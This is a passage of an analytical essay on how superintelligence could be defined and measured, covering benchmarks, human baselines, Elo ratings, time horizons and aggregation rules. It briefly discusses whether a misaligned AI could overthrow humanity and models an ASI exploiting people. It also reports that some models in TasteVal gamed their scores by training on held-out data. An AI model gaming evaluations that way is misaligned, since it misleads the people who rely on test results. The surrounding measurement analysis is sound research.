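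The short-term system is harder to classify because long-term planning is part of many other tasks, such as running a company, fighting a war or raising a child. In a list of fifty domains, the system fails only one if planning counts as a single domain, but it may fail half if each long project counts separately. A regulator who adopts Bostrom's 2014 definition might count the system as a superintelligence and prepare for years-long plots that it cannot carry out.

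A regulator who worries only about machines that could take over by themselves might make the opposite mistake and dismiss the system, even though a government could do the planning and use the system's week-long bursts of weapons research in its strategy. A forecaster who asks only about decisive strategic advantage could also miss that the system puts most lawyers, programmers and translators out of work.

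Under a general definition that ignores costs, the slow system would count as superintelligent when hardly anything had changed, since few employers would pay $10 million for a day's work. A strategic definition would mostly exclude it, because a break-in that takes months to prepare may fail if the target has updated its software. But one very expensive answer can still be worth having if it is the design of a new weapon or a cheaper AI.

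The expense may not last either. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the slow system's $10 million task would cost about $2,400 after six years and less than $10 after ten. Forecasters who excluded the system because of its price would have ignored several years' warning. The Legg-Hutter measure would count the system, because the measure does not depend on how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it the more intelligent of the two.

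### Ability and power

Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on its resources and rivals as well as its intelligence. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, although Soviet physicists were about as able as American ones. A copy of an AI on an isolated computer has much less power than an equally able copy with a bank account and access to a factory. A system that would give a decisive advantage to a company with no rivals might not do so if four other companies had equally capable systems. A hacking superpower may also disappear if defenders use the same AI to find and fix flaws first.

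A laboratory can test a system's abilities before releasing it, but measuring the system's strategic advantage also requires knowing what everyone else has. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats the step from ability to power as an open question, namely whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Some limits would apply to any mind. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments on living things and economies run in real time unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them, and that building things takes time, energy and materials. Missing information is another limit. Dominitz and Manski point out that response rates to recent US election polls are commonly below 2%. No analyst, however intelligent, can tell from those responses how everyone else will vote, and polling more people in the same way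 doesn't help. An AI with access to everyone's private messages could do better, but because of that access rather than its intelligence.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) uses a simple model to show how much an ASI's surroundings matter. An ASI that cares nothing for people wants zinc, which they own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. In the first version, people can punish theft, for example by limiting the ASI's electricity. The ASI expects them to do so if punishment costs them less than the theft would, so it buys the zinc.

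In the next two versions, the ASI is too strong to punish. If there are rival ASIs nearby, people can move some of their production to a rival that steals less. If there are none, people have nowhere to go, but they still produce less once they have lost everything. Either way, the ASI may prefer to take only a share of the zinc each year. It does so if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here *S* is what the ASI gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* is what it then gets in each later year, and *T* is what it gets every year if it takes only a share. The ASI's patience, δ, is the value it puts on next year's zinc compared with this year's. If *S* is 10, *s* is 2 and *T* is 6, the ASI holds back when δ is at least 0.5. With a δ of 0.9, taking a share for ever is worth 60 to it, while taking everything at the start is worth 28.

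In the last version, the ASI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, so there is little to steal, and an ASI that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the ASI and the ASI is impatient. So training AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more destructive.

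The model supports the narrow point that equally able systems can treat people very differently. Its optimistic conclusion depends on people remaining worth exploiting. Thompson defends this assumption by arguing that an ASI would have better uses for its own computing power than producing zinc. But people also take up land and energy. If the ASI could replace them with machines that produced as much as it would have taken from them, *s* would rise to equal *T*, and no value of δ below 1 would make it hold back.

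## Fixing the conditions and measuring the gap in one domain

Once a definition lists the abilities that count, a tester has to compare the system with people on each one. The result can depend heavily on the test conditions, including whether the people may use AI.

### Time, money, copies and tools

The time limit alone can determine whether AI or human experts score higher. In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. Human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both sides had two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With a total of 32 hours, which each side could divide among several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the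 best agent. The agents made quick progress at first but gained little from extra time.

Newer models make better use of long computing budgets. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and experts eight AI research problems, with up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip and five days to use them. After the first 30 hours of computing, 21% of runs by GPT-5, a 2025 model, still improved their result, compared with 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better overall than the best expert attempts.

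People may still outperform AI systems over longer periods. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But a system could fail this demanding test and still do better than most researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave both sides the same amount of computing for their experiments, but not the same amount of money. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including pay, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the cost of one expert run, the model could have made 32 attempts and submitted the best. It is less clear how much a bigger budget for each attempt would have helped. When they made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its cost rose by 53% and its efficiency by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range for the efficiency estimate included no gain.

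The way they counted attempts also favoured the humans, because the model's result is an average over six runs per problem, while the human result is the best of about three people's attempts. But the best of three randomly chosen experts is, on average, only at the 75th percentile of experts.

Whether people may use AI is harder to settle, because AI is now part of how researchers work. In TasteVal, an AI agent wrote and ran the code for both sides, and Jaffe and Sherburn let the experts use AI for anything except designing experiments or interpreting the results. This suits their purpose of isolating one skill, but it compares AI with experts who have excellent programming help and no one to discuss their ideas with, which is not how most of them work.

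A tester who does allow AI has to specify which one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly gave each person one of two models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If the rule is that people may use "current AI tools", the threshold could therefore rise considerably within a year. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by allowing the humans only the technology available in 2010.

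### Who the humans are

The *human baseline* is the measured performance of real people on the tasks. In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 of these baselines and concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims of superhuman performance. They recommend that testers define the population they want to compare AI with, recruit a large enough sample of it, give people and AI the same tasks and instructions, and report how they chose, trained and paid the participants.

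Each of these choices can make an AI look better or worse. METR's main measure of AI progress, for example, depends on how long people take to complete tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the people it hires attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. They are skilled but new to the project, so METR thinks they probably take longer than professionals who do similar work every day, which makes the AI look better.

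Small samples add more uncertainty. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, and for some tasks it uses an estimate because it has no reliable human time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every AI's score by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed attempts would raise the scores by 28–47%, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.

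Pay matters because people who have no reason to try hard make an AI look better than it is. METR asks its participants to work as quickly as possible and has paid bonuses for speed or success. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid their experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began. A model was trained on much of that literature, so an expert who hasn't prepared is at a disadvantage that has little to do with ability. When testing a claim of superintelligence, it makes sense to err toward a strong baseline, since a system far above the human level should beat it anyway.

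### Win rates and Elo ratings

After settling the conditions and the people, a tester still needs a unit for the gap. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Test scores can usually show which of two systems is better, but ten extra points may be a minor gain on one test and a breakthrough on another. If Lewis is right, "far above" will mean something slightly different in each unit, so a definition has to specify which unit it uses.

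The simplest measure of the gap is the system's win rate against experts. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the model, with up to 12 hours to improve working programs, beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. In a win rate, a program that runs 1% faster than the expert's counts as much as one that runs a hundred times faster.

The Elo rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, turns win rates into a scale. If *D* is one player's rating minus the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

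E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equal players each expect to score 0.5 per game, a player 400 points ahead expects 0.91, and a player 800 points ahead expects 0.99. If we treat each scientific coding task as a game, 86 wins in 100 amount to a lead of about 315 points.

The best-known gap between superhuman and human performance is in chess. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, a human record. By 2025, a leading list of computer ratings put the program Stockfish at around 3,650, about 770 points higher. The Elo formula predicts that Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.2 points in 100 games against it, the equivalent of two or three draws.

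But this figure is less exact than it looks, because the two ratings come from different pools of players. Carlsen earned his in hours-long games against people, while the programs' ratings come almost entirely from much faster games against other programs. An Elo rating describes a player's results against a particular pool of opponents, and very few games connect these two pools.

Large gaps are also hard to measure in games played on equal terms. Ignoring draws, a player with a lead of 800 points would win all 100 games of a match about 37% of the time, and one with a lead of 1,200 points would do so about 90% of the time. A perfect score would therefore not show which lead the player had. A handicap can help measure the gap. Versions of the program Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, which is better evidence of the gap's size than another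 hundred wins on equal terms.

Elo can be used outside games wherever a judge can choose between two answers, but the rating then depends on the judge as well as on the players. The pool must also include humans if the ratings are to compare AI with people. A ranking of AI models against one another can show that the newest is 400 points ahead of last year's, but not whether either could beat an expert.

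### Resource ratios

Another way to express a gap is to measure how much less of some resource the system needs to match a person. Jaffe and Sherburn use the computing time spent on experiments. They define a model's *compute multiplier* as the time the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert attempt took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. They combine the multipliers for the eight problems with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 2 on one problem and 0.5 on another cancel out.

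Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it is 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight problems and a model's results often differ enormously between them.

At this ratio, a laboratory with fixed hardware would get results 2.3 times as fast. But it would not need 2.3 times fewer chips, because each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time. Running more chips side by side gives researchers fewer chances to learn from one result before planning the next.

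The main weakness is that a large saving in resources can come from a small difference in quality. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.98 after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours to reach 1.00. A model that is always 0.02 ahead will reach 1.00 after 20 hours, so it gets a multiplier of 2 for a lead that few people would call large.

Something like this may explain a difference in Jaffe and Sherburn's results. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months. The quality of their final results relative to the experts', regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023 and shows no clear acceleration. Depending on the measure, a forecaster could use the same experiment to argue that AI research ability is growing explosively or that it is growing steadily.

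A simple ratio also stops showing improvement once a model passes the expert's best score, because it doesn't measure how far past that score the model goes. Jaffe and Sherburn partly fix this by comparing the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then converting the result into expert units. Each of these models' figures therefore combines two comparisons, one between models and one between a model and people, and an error in either affects it.

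The lead may also be specific to problems with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models, the models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although four problems were too few to rule out chance. The experts were not tested this way and might have lost as much. They were better than Fable 5.1 at one skill that matters for research, telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

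### Time horizons

METR expresses an AI's ability as a *time horizon*. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the AI to succeed half the time. The AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not necessarily mean that it works for two hours.

METR first times people on each task, then runs the AI on it several times. It fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

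P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *P* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. This is the same kind of curve as Elo's. The tasks act as the opponents, and the logarithm of the human time is their rating.

That rating is only roughly right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, while longer tasks got steadily harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

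A horizon also hides how much success rates vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have results that a computer can check.

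By 2026 the leading models' horizons were becoming too long to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The best models at the end of 2026 therefore probably have horizons beyond 16 hours, but a precise figure would be unreliable.

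Long tasks cause trouble for two reasons. First, METR has few of them. METR (2026) explained in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged collection take people eight hours or more. Second, the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses, because it is expensive to pay several experts to spend weeks on the same problem when some of the experts will fail.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues try to extend the range. They add much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require more judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check, but did worse on work that needs judgement.

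Real work is less tidy than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, though some of that difference may come from the extrapolation rather than from the messiness of real work.

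ErnestScribbler found that the rate at which time horizons double changes by less than 10% under every variation in the analysis, even though the horizons themselves can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Time horizons are therefore better for measuring how fast AI is improving than for determining whether it has reached a particular level, such as the threshold in a definition of superintelligence.

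They also don't cover the tasks that matter most for a high bar. A task that takes one expert ten years, or about 20,000 working hours, is 1,250 times as long as METR's 16-hour limit. Timing people on such tasks would take a decade, and there is no human time to measure for a problem that no human has solved.

### A gap can be detectable and still be tiny

Instead of setting a minimum size for the gap, a definition can require that the gap be statistically significant. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, does this in a ladder of AI levels inspired by the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. Superintelligence is the top level. To reach it, a system has to outperform teams of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, in every family of tasks by a margin of

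m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

Here *A* and *H* are the average scores of the AI and the experts on a scale from 0 to 1, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores across tasks, and *n* is the number of tasks. The denominator is the standard error, which measures how far the average lead could be off by chance. Chojecki suggests requiring *m* to be at least 2, which means a lead of at least two standard errors.

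However, the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a smaller lead passes on a longer test. If *s* is 0.2, the smallest lead that passes is as follows.

| Tasks in the family | Smallest lead that passes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.179 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 |

A system that averages 0.81 against the experts' 0.80 would fail a test with 100 tasks and pass one with 1,600, although the system would be no better. The developer could therefore turn a failure into a pass by adding tasks.

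This is one of six requirements on Chojecki's scale, so a trivial lead over people would not be enough. The system also has to keep improving itself, for example, and its overall score has to be well above the level that counts as full AGI. But none of the other requirements sets a minimum size for the lead over human experts, which is what most people mean by superintelligence.

*TasteBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which of two food products a panel of consumers will rate more highly. The median panelist agrees with the rest of the panel on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model agrees with the panel on 66.1%. Testing enough pairs could establish a lead of 1.1 percentage points with near certainty, but the lead would still be small.

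The remedy is to set a minimum gap and require the whole confidence interval to be above it. In TasteVal, the best estimate of Opus 5.5's efficiency relative to the best expert attempts is 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval is above 1, so the model is more efficient than those attempts. If a definition required a system to be at least twice as efficient, the best estimate would pass but the interval would not, and the tester would need more problems to settle the question. Under this rule, a longer test makes the verdict more reliable without lowering the required gap.

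### Ceilings

Some tasks leave no room for a large gap because people already do them almost perfectly. If the best human scores 97% on an exam, no machine can lead by more than three percentage points. Arbital's definition allows "optimal" performance as an alternative to a large gap, so such tasks don't disqualify a system, but they still cannot show that it is far better than any human.

One response is to compare errors instead of scores. A system that scores 99.7% on that exam makes a tenth as many errors as the human. This is sometimes the right comparison, since a tenfold drop in fatal errors would matter a great deal in surgery. But at this level, many of the system's remaining errors on the exam may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

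A noisy answer key can put the ceiling well below a perfect score. The consumers in TasteBench agree with one another so little that even an excellent predictor could match the panel's ranking on only about 82.5% of pairs. This ceiling is 17.5 points above the median panelist, and the best model has covered 1.1 of those points, or about 6%. The model therefore has about 16 points left to gain, although its score is about 34 points short of 100%.

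Chance similarly limits prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, then repeated some of the experiments to see how much the scores varied by chance. Guessing that the next score would equal the last gave an error of 0.608 on their scale. Chance alone accounts for an error of at least 0.211, which no predictor could avoid. The models' error was about halfway between the two. A definition of superintelligence that includes forecasting therefore has to measure a system's lead against what it is possible to predict.

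Test designers can also choose tasks that leave more room to score above the experts. The best possible scores on the TasteVal problems are far higher than the experts' scores, and for most of the problems the only limit is a theoretical one set by the data. Such tasks are easier to find in engineering, where a program can nearly always be made faster, than in diagnosis, where no answer can improve on correctly identifying whether a patient has measles.

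### Answers that no human can grade

Measurement is harder when a task has plenty of room above the human level but people have to judge the answers. Human graders work well as long as the system is worse than they are. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's own researchers considered none of the designs useful. There is little reason to doubt that verdict, but the researchers might not have recognised designs far better than anything they could produce.

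Anthropic ran into a version of this difficulty when it built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's choice 77% of the time. To get even that much agreement, Anthropic looked for cases where people agree. This makes the benchmark more reliable, but it also tends to remove the cases where unusually good judgement would show.

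Suppose the researchers choose the better proposal in 90% of the pairs. A system that always recognised the better proposal would score 90%, while one that imitated the researchers could score 100%. A higher score can therefore mean worse judgement once a system is better than the graders. The method in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* can show that a system beats the average grader, but not by how much once the graders' mistakes account for most of the disagreement.

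Formal proof avoids human grading when a question can be stated precisely. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof, however long it is and whether or not anyone understands it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but this is usually much easier than finding the proof. The same applies to any problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors. Mathematicians still have to judge whether a result was worth proving, because a proof checker shows only that it is correct.

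Real outcomes can settle questions for which no proof is possible. Forecasting contests score predictions against what happens, and TasteVal scores a model's experiments by how well the resulting AI performs instead of asking experts whether the ideas look promising. This works best when results arrive quickly and often and depend little on luck. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes less than ten minutes, whereas a government may need thirty years to find out whether a pension reform was wise, and even then it cannot observe what a different reform would have done.

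The measured outcome also has to be the one people care about. Some models in TasteVal raised their scores by breaking the rules, most often by training on data reserved for checking their work. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for violations, confirmed each one by hand, and discarded the affected results. Detecting cheating may be the hardest part of testing a system much more capable than its auditors.

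Head-to-head play needs no judge of quality if the rules determine who has won. A grandmaster may be unable to explain why Stockfish made a move but can still tell when it has given checkmate. The same is true of contests in which one side attacks a computer network and the other defends it, and of trading over a period long enough to average out luck. But a contest shows only that a system is better than the opponents it has met, and it rewards whatever wins under those rules. A public debate decided by audience vote still relies on human judges, and a persuasive speaker can win with a bad argument.

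The gap is harder to measure in philosophy, much of politics and the choice of which research problems to pursue. There is no proof to check, results come late or never, and a contest would need a human judge. METR's update included a test in which models scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. If a future model disagreed with the human scores because its judgement was better, the same test would count that as a failure too. A definition that covers virtually all domains has to include some of this work. It can specify a panel of judges, but then no system could be shown to be far better than they are. If it leaves the work out, it requires less than its wording suggests.

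## Combining many domains into one verdict

A lead in chess is measured in Elo points, a lead in research in computing time saved, and a lead in an exam in percentage points. Calling a system superintelligent overall requires combining such results, but these units can't be converted into one another. Ratios don't solve this, because they depend on which quantities the tester divides. Stockfish's rating is about 1.27 times Magnus Carlsen's highest, but adding 1,000 points to every chess rating would lower the ratio to 1.20 without changing any predicted result. Stockfish is more than 80 times as strong if strength is measured by the odds that the Elo formula implies.

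An *aggregation rule* turns results in many domains into one score or verdict. The choice of rule matters because AI systems have jagged profiles, meaning that their abilities are uneven across domains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". If AI systems were far ahead of people in every domain, any sensible rule would give the same verdict.

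### One system under five rules

Suppose a system produces work of the same quality as the human comparator, but is 16 times as fast at programming, 4 times as fast at writing, and half as fast at planning and at negotiating. The first column of figures in the table shows the result under each of five common rules.

| Aggregation rule | Four domains | Programming split into three | Planning split into three |
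|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.25 | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 4 | 1.26 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.93 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of domains in which the system leads | 50% | 67% | 33% |

The arithmetic mean suits substitutable work, where more of one product makes up for less of another. If an hour of human work earns the same in all four domains, a system that divides its time equally among them earns 5.25 times as much as the human. A firm that could choose freely would use the system only for programming and earn 16 times as much as the human.

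The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the four figures multiplied together, suits proportional gains because doubling the system's speed at negotiating raises the mean as much as doubling its speed at programming. Jaffe and Sherburn used it to combine their eight research problems. Unlike the arithmetic mean, it also gives consistent answers when we reverse the comparison. The human is 1/16, 1/4, 2 and 2 times as fast as the system. By the arithmetic mean, the system is 5.25 times as fast as the human, yet the human is 1.08 times as fast as the system. By the geometric mean, the system is twice as fast as the human, and the human is half as fast as the system.

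For bottlenecked work, the harmonic mean is the right choice, as in Imas and colleagues' model of firms. Take a project that needs one day of human work in each domain, one after the other. The human finishes in four days. The system needs 1/16 + 1/4 + 2 + 2 days, or about 4.3, so it is 0.93 times as fast. Even if it could program and write instantly, it would still need four days, the same as the human.

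Judging a system by its minimum score across domains makes sense when weakness in one domain is dangerous. An autopilot that navigates far better than any human but lands half as well as one should not fly passengers alone, however much its navigation improves. Arbital's definition of superintelligence works like a minimum, because failure in a single domain disqualifies a system. Definitions that require superiority in "most" or "virtually all" domains instead count the domains in which a system is superior. The system in the earlier example fails under such a definition because it is superior in only 50% of domains, and a bigger lead in programming would not change that.

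All of these rules depend on how the tester divides up the domains. Suppose the tester lists websites, databases and phone apps as three domains instead of one called programming, and the system is 16 times as fast as the human at each. The same system's harmonic mean rises from 0.93 to 1.35, so it now counts as faster than the human overall, and it now leads in most domains. Splitting planning into three has the opposite effect. A developer or a critic could therefore shift the verdict the way they want by choosing which domains to split.

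The minimum stays at 0.5 in the table only because the system is equally fast at all parts of each domain. Performance in real domains is less even, so dividing them more finely usually reveals something the system is worse at and lowers the minimum. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing domains by weighting every possible environment by its simplicity, but their result then depends on which reference computer is used to measure simplicity.

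### Ten equally weighted abilities

One protection against such manipulation is to use a list of domains drawn up for another purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues take theirs from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and leaves out physical ones such as touch and movement. A score of 100% corresponds to a well-educated adult who is highly proficient in everything the tests cover.

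In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI" gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. GPT-5 got the full ten points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only four for visual processing and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is a poor indication of what models can do in late 2026.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, praises the score for fixing its domains in advance, since a system cannot pass by excelling at a few favourable ones. But it separates the theory, which is older than the dispute about AGI, from Hendrycks and colleagues' own choices, including the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and gives half the total weight to sensory and motor ability. A model that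 had no body but was perfect in the other four domains would score 50%, compared with 80% if all five domains had equal weight. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Their total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and recalculates the scores with averages that let strengths offset weaknesses less.

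| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% (57% in the original) |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over the range from harmonic to arithmetic | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's 16% depends so heavily on the tiny number Fourati substitutes for zeros that it isn't a real measurement. Fourati makes the substitution because a geometric mean is zero whenever one of the scores is zero. Replacing GPT-5's zero with 1% would give about 39%.

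Fourati supports the 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, depending on the model version, on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract puzzles. This is weak support because the ARC-AGI-2 score is a percentage on one set of puzzles, while the 24% is relative to a well-educated adult, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match.

The result also depends on how abilities are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing long-term memories and retrieving them as two abilities. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, counted them as one in an earlier list of the theory's broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces. Newer versions of the theory separate them. Merging them again and averaging GPT-5's scores of 0 and 4 out of 10 raises its arithmetic mean from 57% to 61% and its true geometric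 mean from 0% to 54%.

Strength in other domains seems to compensate only partly for weak memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers make up for missing long-term storage by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as an entire codebase. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

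The AGI score has a clear human reference point but does not measure ability above it. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture would get the same ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's 2014 wording, and do not give it a score.

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed cognitive profiles that extend further up the human range and give a separate percentile for each of ten faculties. But percentiles can't exceed 100, so a system slightly better than everyone tested would have the same profile as one a thousand times better.

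### Benchmark stitching and the Epoch index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index with no upper limit. The index has to account for developers testing different models on different benchmarks, and for models outgrowing a benchmark within a few years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index, called stitching, and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

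The method borrows from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula has the same form as Elo's, with benchmarks in place of opponents. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores.

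Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one. Model B scores 90% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, and model C scores 90% on the hard one. Going from 50% to 90% takes 22 points of capability, so B is 22 points above A and C is 22 points above B. C is therefore 44 points above A, although the two were never scored on the same benchmark.

Benchmark slopes differ a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, an earlier set of abstract puzzles. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point gain can therefore look modest or dramatic, depending on which benchmark a reader knows.

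Epoch AI's index has no human reference point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and explains that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continued, it would reach about 190 in mid-2028, but nobody could tell from that score whether the model was better than a scientist or a research field.

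People are hard to place on the scale. Every benchmark's curve rises with capability, so whoever has the higher number should do better on every benchmark. But most adults did better than the leading models of 2024 on ARC-AGI's puzzles and far worse on graduate-level science questions. Any single number for the average adult would give the wrong result for one of these comparisons.

The index has no maximum, so in principle it can register levels above the best human, but only while there are benchmarks hard enough to measure them. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a superintelligence that scored 99% on every test would be left out.

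The index also reflects the biases of its benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, as with the domains in the example above. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. A system like the invented hacker might therefore look harmless on the general index, though Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cybersecurity.

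A high index value does not guarantee that a model can do a job, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest values on its index.

### The general factor in people and in AI

The best argument for a single scale is that people's abilities are correlated, and a general component accounts for around 40% of the differences between people. This raises the question of whether AI models have a similar component.

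At first sight, AI models have a stronger version of it. Ho and colleagues found that one capability number per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. They seem to have calculated these percentages from the same scores they used to fit the formula, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it is. Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching a sound framework for extrapolating AI capabilities.

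But the data have more than one dimension. Ho and colleagues report an analysis by Greg Burnham, who used essentially the same data and found that two components explain most of the variation. The first is roughly the general capability that the index measures. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models tend to combine strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues also saw a related pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better at fixing software than its capability number predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images, and some of Google's models showed the reverse.

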